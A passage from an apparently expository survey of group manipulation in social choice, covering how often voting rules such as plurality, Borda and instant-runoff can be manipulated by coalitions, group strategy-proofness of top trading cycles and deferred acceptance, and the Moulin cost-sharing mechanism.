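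Antiplurality does better because a coalition trying to elect the runner-up cannot reduce the votes against her, since none of its members were voting against her already. If she has more than a third of all the votes against, some other candidate must have fewer, whatever the coalition does, so she cannot win. Under impartial culture, this happens half the time. Pritchard and Wilson show in *Asymptotics of the minimum manipulating coalition size for positional voting rules* that, among rules that give points for each place in the ranking, only antiplurality keeps a positive chance of being safe from coalitions of every size.

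Groups of voters can manipulate a much larger share of elections when there are more candidates. *Manipulable outcomes within the class of scoring voting rules* (2019) reports simulations under impartial anonymous culture in which the share of manipulable plurality elections rises from 29% with three candidates to 87% with four and 99.5% with five. For Borda, the figures are 50%, 96% and 99.8%.

### Why instant-runoff voting is harder to exploit

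Under impartial culture, where each voter independently picks a ranking of the candidates at random, the probability that a group of voters can manipulate a three-candidate runoff approaches only 16.9% as the number of voters grows. Lepelley and Fabrice Valognes found this limit in 1999, and de Panafieu, Durand and Perarnau (2026) extended the analysis to more candidates in *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV*. With four or more candidates, the limit for the two-round runoff is 100%.

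The proof constructs the coalition's plan. Suppose there are four candidates, each with about 25% of the first choices, and W wins. About half the voters prefer X to W, and they form the coalition. If 70% of them put X first and the other 30% put a third candidate, Y, first, X gets 35% of the first choices and Y gets 27.5%. W is eliminated, and X beats Y in the final with about 52%. With three candidates, W starts with a third of the first choices, and no split of the coalition elects X. Y can overtake W only if less than two thirds of the coalition put X first, but X can beat Y only if more than two thirds do.

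This plan fails under IRV because IRV removes candidates one at a time. The explanation relies on the idea of a Super Condorcet Winner, a term from *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* (Durand, 2025). Like an ordinary Condorcet winner, she beats every other candidate head to head, but she also has more than a third of the first choices among any three candidates that include her, more than a quarter among any four, and so on.

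No coalition can stop a Super Condorcet Winner from winning under IRV. Suppose a coalition wants to elect X instead. Every member prefers X to the Super Condorcet Winner, and X must stay in the race until the end to win. The members' honest ballots therefore never count for the Super Condorcet Winner, so the members cannot lower her total by voting differently. She always has more than an average share of the votes, so she never comes last and is never eliminated.

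In the example above, B is a Super Condorcet Winner because she wins both head-to-head contests and has 35% of the first choices. Suppose instead that first choices are 45 for A, 30 for B and 25 for C, and that B's supporters split evenly between A and C for second place. B still wins if everyone votes honestly, but she now has less than a third of the first choices. If six of A's supporters vote for C instead, the first round becomes 39 for A, 30 for B and 31 for C. B is eliminated, and A beats C by 54 to 46.

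IRV is safe from manipulation whenever there is a Super Condorcet Winner, and sometimes when there isn't. Under impartial culture, those exceptions become negligible in large electorates, which allowed de Panafieu and colleagues to calculate how often IRV is manipulable. As the number of voters grows, the share of manipulable elections approaches 35% with four candidates, 50% with five, 88% with ten and 96% with fourteen. The limit stays below 100% for any fixed number of candidates, but IRV would offer little protection in a crowded race if voters really chose their rankings at random.

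### The square-root threshold

These percentages count an election as manipulable even if the coalition would have to include half the electorate. A small coalition may be unable to overcome the winner's lead.

Under impartial culture with n voters, each candidate has the same expected share of first choices. Because the votes are independent, their variances add, so each candidate's total has a variance proportional to n and a standard deviation proportional to √n. The deviations are approximately normal by the central limit theorem. The first candidate's lead over the second is therefore usually of order √n too, and under plurality the smallest successful coalition is roughly as large as that lead.

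Under plurality with three candidates and a million voters, each candidate gets about 333,000 first choices, but Pritchard and Wilson's formula implies an average lead of about 490. A coalition of 50 could change the result about 7% of the time, while one of several thousand almost always could. Under Borda, changing the result takes about 850 voters on average. Pritchard and Wilson show that plurality is more vulnerable than Borda to coalitions of any given size in this model, although the shares under impartial anonymous culture suggest the opposite.

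The threshold applies to far more rules than these. Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein proved that, for rules that award points by position, a coalition much smaller than √n can almost never change the winner in a large electorate of n voters, while one much larger than √n can almost always elect anyone it likes. Lirong Xia and Vincent Conitzer extended this to a class that includes almost all common voting rules. In *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2012) showed that the chance of success for a coalition of c√n members rises smoothly from zero to one as c increases.

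Their argument for large coalitions starts from a candidate who has some fixed chance of winning, however small. When votes are independent, changing at most a constant multiple of √n ballots is almost always enough to elect her. A coalition whose size is a large enough multiple of √n will almost certainly include enough voters with each ranking to make those changes. The coalition can then elect her, but its members may not all want to. Pritchard and Wilson count only voters who prefer the new winner, and still find a threshold of order √n for the rules they study, except in the antiplurality elections that no coalition can change.

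The result depends heavily on its assumptions. Mossel and colleagues require votes to be drawn independently from a common distribution, and every candidate to keep some chance of winning as the electorate grows. Suppose each of a million voters independently votes for A with probability 45%, B with probability 35% and C with probability 20%. A's expected lead is 100,000 votes, so a coalition of a few thousand can't change the winner. Votes that depend on each other can also produce large leads. Under impartial anonymous culture, for example, the lead is typically a fixed fraction of the electorate, so the coalition has to grow in proportion to n. Real voters see the same news and belong to the same parties, so the square root is probably a poor guide to an election that isn't close.

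### Evidence from real preferences

Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, tested all the standard rules that use rankings on two datasets. One contains 11,215 elections with 3 to 11 candidates, created from Netflix ratings. The other contains 10,044 elections based on ballots from 162 political contests, collected by the US electoral reform group FairVote. For each rule, he looked at how often some group of voters could have obtained a winner they all preferred.

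IRV was manipulable in less than 12% of the Netflix elections for every number of candidates. Under impartial culture, the limit for 11 candidates is 91%, so this random model greatly overstates how often IRV can be manipulated. Most rules were manipulable considerably less often on the political ballots than on the Netflix ratings, but the rules ranked in nearly the same order.

Durand explains this order with a model that adds one feature to impartial culture. With probability θ, a voter adopts a common reference ranking, and otherwise she draws one at random. A larger θ puts the strongest candidate further ahead. Each rule has a critical value of θ. In large electorates, a coalition can almost always succeed below that value and almost never above it.

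For plurality with m candidates, the critical value of θ is (m − 2)/(3m − 2). The strongest candidate has a share θ + (1 − θ)/m of the first choices. A share (1 − θ)/2 of the voters prefer any given rival to her, and they can all vote for that rival. The two shares are equal at the critical value. With three candidates, the critical value is 1/7 and both shares are 3/7.

| Rule | Critical θ, 3 candidates | 5 candidates | Limit with many candidates |
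|---|---|---|---|
| IRV | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Two-round runoff | 0% | 9% | 20% |
| Maximin, Ranked Pairs, Schulze, Young | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Baldwin, Nanson, Kemeny, Dodgson | 14% | 20% | 25% |
| Plurality | 14% | 23% | 33% |
| Black | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Borda | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Antiplurality | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The rules in the third, fourth and sixth rows always elect a Condorcet winner if there is one, but maximin and its relatives resist coalitions best. Their critical value stays at 1/7 as candidates are added, because burying the winner involves only three candidates: the winner, the coalition's candidate and one other who can beat the winner after the coalition lies. Plurality gets worse because extra candidates reduce the winner's share of first choices.

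The real data fit these groups well. The shares of manipulable elections differed by less than half a percentage point within the maximin group, and within the Baldwin group apart from some uncertainty about Dodgson. The model predicts that the two-round runoff becomes worse than maximin at around nine candidates, and in the Netflix data this happened between seven and eight. The model was less accurate for a few rules, including Bucklin, which elects the candidate with the best median rank.

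A voting rule can elect Condorcet winners and keep IRV's resistance to manipulation by groups. One hybrid elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and uses IRV otherwise. With three candidates, its critical value is zero, like IRV's.

The data have some limitations. The 10,044 political elections are randomly altered versions of only 162 originals, and many voters had not ranked every candidate, so Durand filled in the missing ranks at random. Some of the original ballots may have been strategic already. Neither dataset covers approval voting or other rules that do not use rankings.

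Groups also won't necessarily manipulate every election that they could. The calculations assume that the coalition sees every ballot, coordinates perfectly and faces no response from its opponents. De Panafieu and colleagues suggest treating the figures for large electorates as a measure of regret, meaning how often a group would learn after an honest vote that it could have done better. On this reading, IRV's low rate means that few voters would have good reason to wish they had lied. The rate is a weaker guide to whether organised groups will try to manipulate an election, because they have to guess beforehand how everyone else will vote. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2026) studies lies that a coalition can recognise as promising without knowing how others will vote.

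### Does computational difficulty protect voters?

John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick suggested that computational difficulty might also protect elections. Voters might be able to manipulate a rule in principle, but find it too hard in practice to work out which false ballots to submit. IRV seems a good candidate, because deciding whether even a single voter can manipulate it is NP-complete.

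This hardness result concerns the hardest cases as the number of candidates grows. The best exact algorithm de Panafieu and colleagues cite for coalitions takes time proportional to m! × n, where m is the number of candidates and n is the number of voters. With five candidates, m! is 120, so an election with a million voters takes hundreds of millions of steps, which is easy for a computer. With 14 candidates, m! is about 87 billion, and the algorithm becomes impractical. Hardness therefore offers no protection in a typical election with a handful of candidates.

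Even with many candidates, most cases may be easy. If votes are independent and every candidate has a real chance, we can usually predict whether a coalition has power by comparing its size with √n, so any hard cases would have to be near that threshold. Mossel and colleagues argue that the smooth transition there is a bad sign for anyone relying on computational hardness to prevent manipulation. Many hard computational problems have their worst cases at a sudden transition, while smooth transitions are often associated with easy problems. This analogy is suggestive, but it doesn't prove that the cases near the threshold are easy.

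Experiments have given similar results. In *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (2010), Toby Walsh tested this rule, which is the same as IRV when there is one winner. A coalition of about √n voters could elect a randomly chosen candidate about half the time. As coalitions grew, they went from usually failing to usually succeeding, and this transition was no sharper in larger electorates. Larger coalitions also needed less computation to work out how to vote.

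Durand (2026) ran a more practical test, using his software to check whether a coalition could succeed in each of thousands of elections, some with more than 100,000 voters. The software left very few cases undecided for almost every rule. Dodgson's rule had the highest undecided share, about 5%, but even finding the honest winner under that rule is NP-hard. Computation would probably not be a serious obstacle for an organised group with a computer and good polling.

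De Panafieu and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment by Karine Van der Straeten and others which suggests that the effort of working out a strategic ballot under instant-runoff voting (IRV) can put ordinary voters off trying. Election officials benefit when it is easy to compute the smallest number of ballots that would change a result. That number is also the margin of victory, which auditors need to judge whether faulty software or equipment could have produced the wrong winner.

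## Which matching and allocation rules can a group not manipulate?

When voters may rank three or more candidates in any order, only a dictatorship is safe from manipulation. Rules that assign houses, jobs or school places can resist manipulation without being dictatorships, because each person cares only about what she gets. Some of these rules are strongly group strategy-proof, so they withstand even coalitions in which some members lie to help others and neither gain nor lose themselves.

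### Top trading cycles

In 1974, Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf studied a market in which each person owns one house, needs only one, and ranks all the houses strictly. They credited David Gale with the trading method now called top trading cycles. Everyone points to the owner of her favourite house, who may be herself. At least one cycle always forms because, as *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) explains, following the pointing from any person eventually leads back to someone already met. Everyone in a cycle takes the house of the person she points to and leaves. The others repeat the process with the remaining houses until nobody is left.

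*Group incentive compatibility in a market with indivisible goods* (Sandholtz and Tai, 2024) uses a market with four people, where person 1 owns house 1, person 2 owns house 2, and so on. Each ranking below stops at the person's own house, because an honest person never ends up with a worse one.

| Person | True ranking of houses | House if all are honest | House if person 2 puts house 1 first |
|---|---|---|---|
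| 1 | 2, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3, 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 4, 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 3, 4 | 4 | 3 |

If everyone is honest, persons 1, 2 and 3 form a cycle in the first round and get their favourite houses. Person 4 wants house 3 but keeps her own. Person 2 can help her by pretending to like house 1 best. Persons 1 and 2 then swap houses, person 3 settles for house 4, and person 4 gets house 3. However, person 2 gets a house she likes less than her own.

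A coalition cannot make all its members better off by misreporting their preferences. Consider the first round in which one of its members would leave if everyone were honest. The people who would leave before that round are not in the coalition, and they trade with each other whatever the coalition reports. The member therefore cannot get any of their houses, and she already gets her favourite among the rest when everyone is honest. Because she cannot gain, the rule is weakly group strategy-proof.

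To see that it is also strongly group strategy-proof, suppose a joint lie hurts no member. The members who would leave in that first round cannot gain either, so they get the same houses as before. Now consider a cycle that forms in that round when everyone is honest. A member in it still gets the next person's house, so the two leave together. An honest person in it also gets the next person's house, unless the next person has already left. So nobody in the cycle can leave before the next person does. Since this holds around the whole cycle, they all leave together with the same houses as before. Repeating the argument for each later round shows that the lie changes nothing, so any lie that helps one member must hurt another.

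Roth proved in 1982 that top trading cycles is strategy-proof, and Bird extended the result to groups in 1984. Forty years later, Sandholtz and Tai found a mistake in Bird's proof. Bird had claimed that a person can get a better house only if somebody from an earlier cycle asks for a house from a later one. But in the market above, person 2 helps person 4 by asking for a house from her own cycle. The theorem is still true, and Sandholtz and Tai repaired the proof.

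Ma proved in 1994 that top trading cycles is the only rule in this market that is strategy-proof, individually rational and efficient. A rule is individually rational if nobody ends up with a house she likes less than her own, and efficient if no other allocation would help somebody without hurting anybody. Takamiya showed in 2001 that top trading cycles is also the only individually rational and strongly group strategy-proof rule that can produce every allocation. In *Obvious Group Manipulations and Top Trading Cycles*, Doi, Ikeda and Nakamura (2026) weaken the group condition in Takamiya's theorem. They also recount that the top trading cycles outcome is the only one that no group could improve on by withdrawing and trading its own houses.

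### Rules for houses that nobody owns yet

When a university assigns dormitory rooms, no one owns a room at the start. It could use a serial dictatorship, in which students choose in a fixed order. Svensson proved in 1999 that serial dictatorships are the only strongly group strategy-proof rules that treat all rooms alike. They greatly favor whoever chooses first.

Szilvia Pápai described a much larger family of rules in 2000, called hierarchical exchange. The designer first gives each house to somebody, and one person can get several, then runs top trading cycles. An owner keeps all her houses until she leaves with one, and the rest then pass to people who are still waiting. The designer fixes the order of inheritance in advance, and it may depend on who has already received what. If one person owns everything at each stage, the result is a serial dictatorship.

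Pycia and Ünver (2017), in *Incentive compatible allocation and exchange of discrete resources*, complete the list of efficient and strongly group strategy-proof rules by adding brokers. An owner may keep her house or trade it, but a broker may only trade the house she controls, unless nobody else is left.

Suppose Ann controls house X, Beth owns Y and Cara owns Z, and all three rank X first, Y second and Z third. If Ann owned X, she would keep it, and nobody would trade. If she is instead the broker of X, she must point to her favourite of the houses the others own, which is Y. Beth points to X, so the two swap, and Cara keeps Z. If Ann had ranked Z above Y, she would have swapped with Cara instead. Her ranking of Y and Z therefore determines who gets X. Under hierarchical exchange, a house that everybody ranks first always goes to its initial owner.

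The rule is still efficient, because Ann fails to get X only if somebody else wants it. She can't gain by lying either, since she already gets whichever she prefers of the two houses she can trade for.

Pycia and Ünver's general rules, called trading cycles, limit what brokers may do:

- There is at most one brokered house at a time, and its broker controls no other house.
- The last person left owns everything that remains.
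- A broker keeps her role while at least two of the existing owners are still waiting. If only one is, that owner may take over the brokered house.
- If somebody leaves with a house that another person controlled, and that other person is still waiting, she inherits whatever the leaver owned.

These conditions and lasting ownership ensure that the set of houses a person could obtain never shrinks while she waits. Pycia and Ünver prove that a rule is efficient and strongly group strategy-proof if and only if it is a trading-cycles rule. The hardest part of the proof shows that, under any such rule, every house has either an owner or a broker. The owner is the person who gets the house whenever she ranks it first. If no such person exists, the house has a broker, who gets her second choice whenever everyone ranks that house first.

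A designer can then choose within this family on grounds of fairness. Pycia and Ünver give an example in which a rule with one broker is more equal than any hierarchical exchange. *Balanced House Allocation* (2021) considers rules that give each person her first choice at the same number of preference profiles, and do the same for second and lower choices. Top trading cycles in which each person starts with one house is essentially the only efficient and strongly group strategy-proof rule that meets this condition. The choice of rule matters less if the designer can assign the roles at random. As *Balanced House Allocation* recounts, each person's chances are then the same under every rule in the family.

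Group strategy-proofness rules out gains from joint false reports, but not from false reports followed by trades. Suppose Ann, Beth and Cara choose rooms in that order. Ann wants X most, Beth ranks Y, Z, X, and Cara ranks Y, X, Z. If they are honest, Ann takes X, Beth takes Y and Cara is left with her last choice, Z. But if Ann takes Y, Beth takes Z and Cara gets X. Ann and Cara can then swap, so Ann still gets X and Cara gets her favourite, at Beth's expense. Pápai observed that no efficient and strongly group strategy-proof rule can prevent every such swap. Pycia and Ünver point out that students often need the university's approval to exchange rooms, so the designer may be able to block swaps in other ways.

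### Indifference between houses

All these results assume strict rankings. Suppose person 1 is indifferent between houses 2 and 3 and prefers both to her own, while persons 2 and 3 each rank house 1 first and their own house second. An efficient and individually rational rule must let person 1 trade with one of them. If it picks person 2, person 1 can claim to prefer house 3 to house 2. All reported rankings are then strict, so by Ma's theorem the rule must follow top trading cycles if it is also strategy-proof. Person 1 then trades with person 3, who gains, while person 1 loses nothing. If the rule instead picks person 3, person 1 can help person 2 in the same way by claiming to prefer house 2.

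We could break ties by a fixed order before running top trading cycles. This preserves the weak guarantee, because anyone who strictly gains would also gain under the strict ranking that the rule uses. But it can miss beneficial trades. If person 1 is indifferent between her own house and house 2, and the fixed order puts her own first, she keeps it even when person 2 wants to swap.

The problem also arises in markets without existing owners. Pycia and Ünver cite a 2002 result by Lars Ehlers that no rule is both efficient and strongly group strategy-proof if people may be indifferent between houses. However, *Top Trading Cycles with Indifferences under Matroid Constraints* (2026) describes a rule that is efficient, individually rational and weakly group strategy-proof. A person who trades under this rule is guaranteed one of her equally good favourites, but the rule assigns a specific one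 only at the end.

### Deferred acceptance and favours between proposers

Employers and universities, unlike houses, have preferences over their matches. Gale and Shapley introduced deferred acceptance in 1962 for such two-sided markets, whose sides are traditionally called men and women. Each man proposes to his favourite woman. Each woman holds the best proposal she has received and rejects the others, and the rejected men propose to the next women on their lists. The process ends when no rejected man has anyone left to propose to. The resulting matching is stable, meaning that no man and woman prefer each other to their partners. Among all stable matchings, it gives every man his best partner and every woman her worst.

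Dubins and Freedman (1981), in *Machiavelli and the Gale-Shapley Algorithm*, report an example by Gale, restated here. Man m1 ranks the women w2, w1, w3; man m2 ranks them w1, w2, w3; and man m3 ranks them w1, w3, w2. Woman w1 ranks the men m1, m3, m2, and woman w2 ranks them m2, m1, m3. Woman w3's ranking of the men does not matter.

| Round | Proposals | Rejections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | m1 to w2; m2 and m3 to w1 | w1 rejects m2 |
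| 2 | m2 to w2 | w2 rejects m1 |
| 3 | m1 to w1 | w1 rejects m3 |
| 4 | m3 to w3 | None |

Each man ends up with his second choice. But m3's proposal to w1 gained him nothing and set off all the rejections. If he proposes to w3 first, he still gets her, and m1 and m2 get their favourites. One man can therefore help two others without doing worse himself, so deferred acceptance is not strongly group strategy-proof even for the men. The change makes two women worse off, as w1 drops from her first choice to her last and w2 from her first to her second.

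Dubins and Freedman had expected the strong guarantee to hold until Gale showed them this example. They proved the weak one, that a group of lying men cannot all get better partners. To see why, suppose that all the liars do gain. Call every man who gains a winner, whether he lied or not. If a winner takes the partner of a man who is not a winner, that man and his old partner would rather be together. Both were honest, and deferred acceptance never separates such a pair, so a winner cannot take a non-winner's partner.

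The winners must therefore exchange partners among themselves. The men can propose one at a time without affecting the result. When everyone is honest, the woman who receives the last proposal made by any winner has already rejected the winner she would get under the lie. She is therefore holding another man's proposal, which she now rejects. That man cannot be a winner, because a winner would have to propose again. He must then be honest, but he and the woman would prefer each other to their partners under the lie, which is again impossible. So at least one liar does not gain. In Gale's example, that liar is m3.

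Huang (2006), in *Cheating by Men in the Gale-Shapley Stable Matching Algorithm*, shows that whenever a group's lie helps some men and hurts no liar, the winners exchange partners while their accomplices avoid proposing to women who would have rejected them anyway. No man ends up worse off, including the honest ones. Taking turns cannot reward every accomplice, because each such plan needs at least one who cannot gain from any plan of this kind. The liars can all gain on average only if they accept some risk of a worse partner.

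The weak guarantee extends to more complicated markets. Dubins and Freedman show that it holds when universities admit many students each, by treating each place as a separate university. *Group incentive compatibility for matching with contracts* (Hatfield and Kojima, 2009) extends it to doctors and hospitals who must also agree on terms such as pay, provided that extra offers never make a hospital want a contract it would otherwise have rejected and never reduce the number of contracts it signs. *Group incentive compatibility and welfare for matching with contracts* (Kasuya, 2021) shows that the result can fail under a weaker condition, which roughly restricts only choices that can arise while doctors make their offers. A group of doctors may then have a reason to lie even though no individual doctor does.

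### Lies by the receiving side, and accomplices

A woman can gain by lying under deferred acceptance, even when she acts alone. Gale's example shows this if w1's true ranking of the men is changed to m1, m2, m3. If everyone is honest, she rejects m3 in the first round, he proposes to w3, and the process ends with w1 matched to m2, her second choice. If she instead claims to prefer m3 to m2, the reports are the same as in the original example, so she gets m1 and w2 gets m2, and both women have their first choices.

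Roth showed in 1982 that every stable matching rule can be manipulated by some participant. Deng, Shen and Tang (2015), in *Coalitional Permutation Manipulations in the Gale-Shapley Algorithm*, study groups of women who may reorder their preference lists but not shorten them. They give a fast algorithm for finding a joint lie that is a Nash equilibrium and cannot be improved for one member without hurting another. Finding a lie that makes every member strictly better off is NP-complete, but this is weak protection if the members will accept one that helps some and hurts none.

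A woman can also ask a man to lie for her. Hosseini, Umar and Vaish (2020), in *Accomplice Manipulation of the Deferred Acceptance Algorithm*, give an example with four men and four women:

| Man | His ranking | Woman | Her ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | w3, w2, w1, w4 | w1 | m4, m3, m1, m2 |
| m2 | w1, w4, w2, w3 | w2 | m4, m3, m2, m1 |
| m3 | w2, w4, w1, w3 | w3 | m3, m1, m2, m4 |
| m4 | w2, w1, w3, w4 | w4 | m2, m1, m3, m4 |

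If everyone is honest, w1 receives only one proposal, from m2, her last choice, so reordering her own list cannot help her. But m1 can help her by moving her to the top of his list. She then rejects m2 for m1, which leads m2 to propose to w4 and displace m3, who then proposes to w1. She prefers m3, her second choice, to m1, so she accepts m3 and rejects m1, who gets w3 as before.

Here the accomplice helps women by making an extra proposal, whereas the man in Gale's example helped other men by leaving out a hopeless one. When the accomplice keeps his own partner, he can do the most for the woman he is helping by moving just one woman up his list. The resulting matching is stable under the true preferences, and it leaves no woman worse off and no other man better off. If the accomplice accepts a worse partner, perhaps in return for payment, there may be pairs who would rather be together,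 but he is a member of every such pair.

Hosseini and colleagues ran simulations with random preferences. With eight people on each side, 9.99% of women could gain through an accomplice who lost nothing, compared with 4.18% who could gain by lying themselves. For these figures, each woman could choose any man as her accomplice, but in markets with 40 people on each side, four potential accomplices were enough on average to beat lying alone. Real preferences tend to be more alike than random ones, so the percentages may not hold in real markets. *Two for One & One for All* (2022) considers a man and a woman who both lie for her benefit, and a man who lies to help all the women. It also finds that such lies are available more often than one-sided ones.

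### The choice in school assignment

School assignment requires choosing between these two approaches. Suppose the men in Gale's example are students, the women are schools with one place each, and the women's rankings are the schools' priority lists. Deferred acceptance gives every student his second choice, although m1 and m2 would both like to swap schools.

To use top trading cycles, we let the student with the highest priority at each school own its place. Student m1 owns the place at w1 and m2 owns the one at w2, so they trade and both get their favourite school. m3 gets w3 either way, but now he has a legitimate complaint, because he prefers w1 and has higher priority there than m2, who got in.

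No stable rule can avoid this conflict if students may leave schools off their lists. Under the true rankings in the example, the only stable matching gives all the students their second choices. If each student instead lists only the school he gets under top trading cycles, the only stable matching gives him that school, so any stable rule must select it. This helps m1 and m2 without hurting m3, so in general a stable rule can be at most weakly group strategy-proof for students, not strongly.

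The case for deferred acceptance is that families can understand and challenge a violated priority. Hosseini and colleagues also cite work by Roth on why stability matters to the long-term success of matching markets. The lack of full protection against joint lies may matter little here. Huang showed that a joint lie that hurts none of the lying students hurts no other student either. If priorities come from a lottery and schools don't care whom they admit, it is hard to see who would be harmed. The students also need someone like m3 to stand aside without gaining anything, and he has to be sure that w1 would reject him anyway.

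Top trading cycles is attractive because it gives students an efficient assignment and leaves well-connected families no reason to coordinate their reports. Such coordination is a practical concern, since Pycia and Ünver cite evidence of it in both school choice and organ exchange. But this protection against manipulation covers only students. Schools that write their own rankings may try to use them to influence which students own their places. Schools can also lie under deferred acceptance. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that when schools make the proposals, a well-connected student might persuade an administrator to lie for him.

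Stability seems more important when a priority reflects something a student or school is entitled to, such as a place near home for a disabled child. When priorities only break ties, the two students who miss out on their favourite schools have the stronger complaint. If every school ranks students by the same exam, both methods give the same result, because they let students choose in order of their scores.

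## Can costs be shared so that no group gains by misreporting?

Top trading cycles and deferred acceptance work without money, but the users of many services have to cover the cost of providing them. Suppose some neighbours are considering a shared internet connection. Each knows what access is worth to her, and the operator knows what it would cost to connect any set of them. A cost-sharing mechanism asks each person for her value, then decides who gets the service and what they pay.

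Moulin and Shenker (1996), in *Strategyproof Sharing of Submodular Access Costs*, require that prices are never negative, that people who report honestly are never worse off than without the service, and that anyone can secure the service by reporting a high enough value. Let C(S) be the cost of serving the set of people S. The mechanism is budget-balanced if the payments always add up to exactly C(S). Like most work on cost sharing, Moulin and Shenker use "group strategy-proof" to mean the strong version.

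### The Moulin mechanism

A cost-sharing method specifies what each person would pay for every possible set of users. Let ξ(i, S) be person i's share when the set S gets the service. The method is cross-monotonic if nobody's share rises when more people join, that is, if ξ(i, S) ≥ ξ(i, T) whenever T contains S and i belongs to S. Splitting a fixed cost equally has this property.

Hervé Moulin showed how to turn any cross-monotonic method into a mechanism:

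1. Collect everyone's reported value, and start with the set of all the people.
2. Quote each person in the set her share.
3. Remove anyone who reported less than her share.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until everyone left accepts. These people get the service and pay their shares.

Suppose the service costs 12 however many people use it, and the mechanism splits this equally among the users. Four people value the service at 7, 5, 3.5 and 2, and all report honestly.

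| Round | Values of the people left | Share | Who leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7, 5, 3.5, 2 | 3 | The 2-person |
| 2 | 7, 5, 3.5 | 4 | The 3.5-person |
| 3 | 7, 5 | 6 | The 5-person |
| 4 | 7 | 12 | The 7-person |

Each departure raises the price for those who remain, until nobody gets the service. Yet the four values add up to 17.5, so serving everyone would have produced a surplus of 5.5.

### Why no group can gain

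The Moulin mechanism is strongly group strategy-proof. To see why, suppose a coalition's joint lie leaves no member worse off. Let S be the set of people who get the service if everyone is honest, and S′ the set who get it after the lie. We first check that everyone in S ∪ S′ values the service at least as much as her share of the cost when that whole set is served.

- Anyone in S values the service at least as much as her share in S. By cross-monotonicity, her share in the combined set is no higher.
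- Anyone in S′ who told the truth accepted her share in S′, and her share in the combined set is again no higher.
- A liar who is in S′ but not in S would have had a payoff of zero under honesty. The lie does not hurt her, so her share in S′ is at most her true value, and so is her share in the combined set.

With honest reports, the mechanism starts with everyone, so the set at first includes all of S ∪ S′. As long as it does, these people's shares are no higher than in S ∪ S′, and none of them leaves. They therefore all get the service, so S contains everyone in S′. This means the lie either shrinks the set of users or leaves it unchanged. By cross-monotonicity, nobody then pays less for the service than under honest reports, so no member of the coalition gains.

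The proof depends on how the mechanism treats people who are indifferent. Suppose two people, who value the service at 10 and 6, share a cost of 12. The mechanism offers it to each of them for 6, and both accept. If it instead removed the second person because she only breaks even, the first would face the full 12 and leave too. The second person could then claim a value of 7 so that both were served at 6 each. The first would gain 4, and she would lose nothing.

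A group can still gain by misreporting if its members can make side payments. In the example with four people, the person who values the service at 2 could claim a value of 3, and everyone would get the service for 3 each. She would lose 1, but the person who values it at 7 would gain 4 and could compensate her.

### Covering the cost or serving the right people

An efficient mechanism would serve all four people, but it could not collect enough money from them to cover the cost of 12. The other three people's values add up to 10.5, so it would have to serve the person whose value is 7 whenever she reported more than 1.5. If it charged her more than that, she could report just over 1.5 and pay less. It would have to serve each of the other three at any positive report, because the remaining values add up to more than 12, so it could not charge them anything. It would therefore collect at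 most 1.5 in total.

Green, Kohlberg and Laffont proved in 1976 that no strategy-proof mechanism is always both efficient and budget-balanced. Moulin and Shenker compare the best ways of giving up either efficiency or budget balance.

If we give up budget balance, we have essentially one choice of mechanism. Under the three basic requirements, every efficient and strategy-proof mechanism gives people the same payoffs as the one that charges the maximum prices just calculated. Moulin and Shenker call it the marginal contribution mechanism, because each person's payoff equals the amount she adds to the maximum surplus. It often works like marginal-cost pricing. A user pays the cost of adding the last user if costs depend only on the number of users and it would still be efficient to serve all the other users without her. With the fixed cost of 12, adding the last user costs nothing, but the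 person with value 7 pays 1.5 because the other three values do not add up to 12. Like the pivotal mechanism, the marginal contribution mechanism is vulnerable to coalitions. Suppose it costs 3 to serve one person, 5 to serve two and 6 to serve three, and the values are 4, 1.2 and 1.2. If everyone reports honestly, only the person with value 4 is served, and she pays 3. If the other two also claim a value of 4, all three are served for 1 each. All of them gain, and somebody else has to cover the deficit of 3.

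If we give up efficiency instead, we have many options. Moulin and Shenker assume that costs are submodular, meaning that adding a given person never costs more when more people already have the service. Under this assumption, every budget-balanced and strongly group strategy-proof mechanism that meets the basic requirements gives the same payoffs as some Moulin mechanism. The designer can still choose how to divide the cost. She can put people in a fixed order and charge each person the extra cost of adding them to those before them. Or she can use the Shapley value, which averages these charges over all possible orders. It splits a fixed cost equally, and in a tree-shaped network it splits the cost of each link equally among the people who use it.

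The Shapley value has the smallest worst-case welfare loss of any cross-monotonic method. In the worst case, as in the example, people leave one by one, and each was willing to pay almost her share. The loss is then the sum of the shares that made them leave, minus the cost of serving everyone. Averaged over all orders of departure, the sum of these shares is the same for every budget-balanced method, because the next person to leave a set S has an average share of C(S)/|S|. Shapley shares give the same sum in every order, while any other method gives an above-average sum in some order and so has a larger worst-case loss.

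With a fixed cost of 12 and four people, the loss is largest when their values are just below 12, 6, 4 and 3. These add up to almost 25, so the loss is almost 13 after subtracting the cost. The largest possible deficit under the marginal contribution mechanism is 12, the whole cost.

| Number of people sharing a fixed cost | Largest welfare loss with Shapley shares | Largest deficit with the marginal contribution mechanism |
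|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% of the cost | 100% |
| 3 | 83% | 100% |
| 4 | 108% | 100% |
| 10 | 193% | 100% |

Moulin and Shenker prefer the budget-balanced mechanisms because they resist coalitions and leave the designer more freedom. This argument seems strongest when nobody is willing to cover a deficit. If a city could easily raise the missing 10.5 in the example and did not expect residents to collude, it might reasonably prefer to serve everyone.

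The freedom also depends on submodular costs. If congestion makes each additional person more expensive to serve, essentially the only budget-balanced mechanisms with the strong guarantee are those that take people in a fixed order and charge each one the extra cost of serving them. These mechanisms cannot treat identical people equally.

### Measuring the loss

Moulin and Shenker's measure ranks mechanisms for a given cost function, but it is hard to use to compare different problems. Roughgarden and Sundararajan (2009), in *Quantifying Inefficiency in Cost-Sharing Mechanisms*, looked for a ratio that would allow such comparisons. Feigenbaum and colleagues had shown that the most obvious ratio, the share of the possible surplus that a mechanism achieves, can be zero for any strategy-proof mechanism whose revenue stays within a fixed factor of the cost. Even for very simple cost functions,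 such a mechanism serves nobody at some values where a surplus is available.

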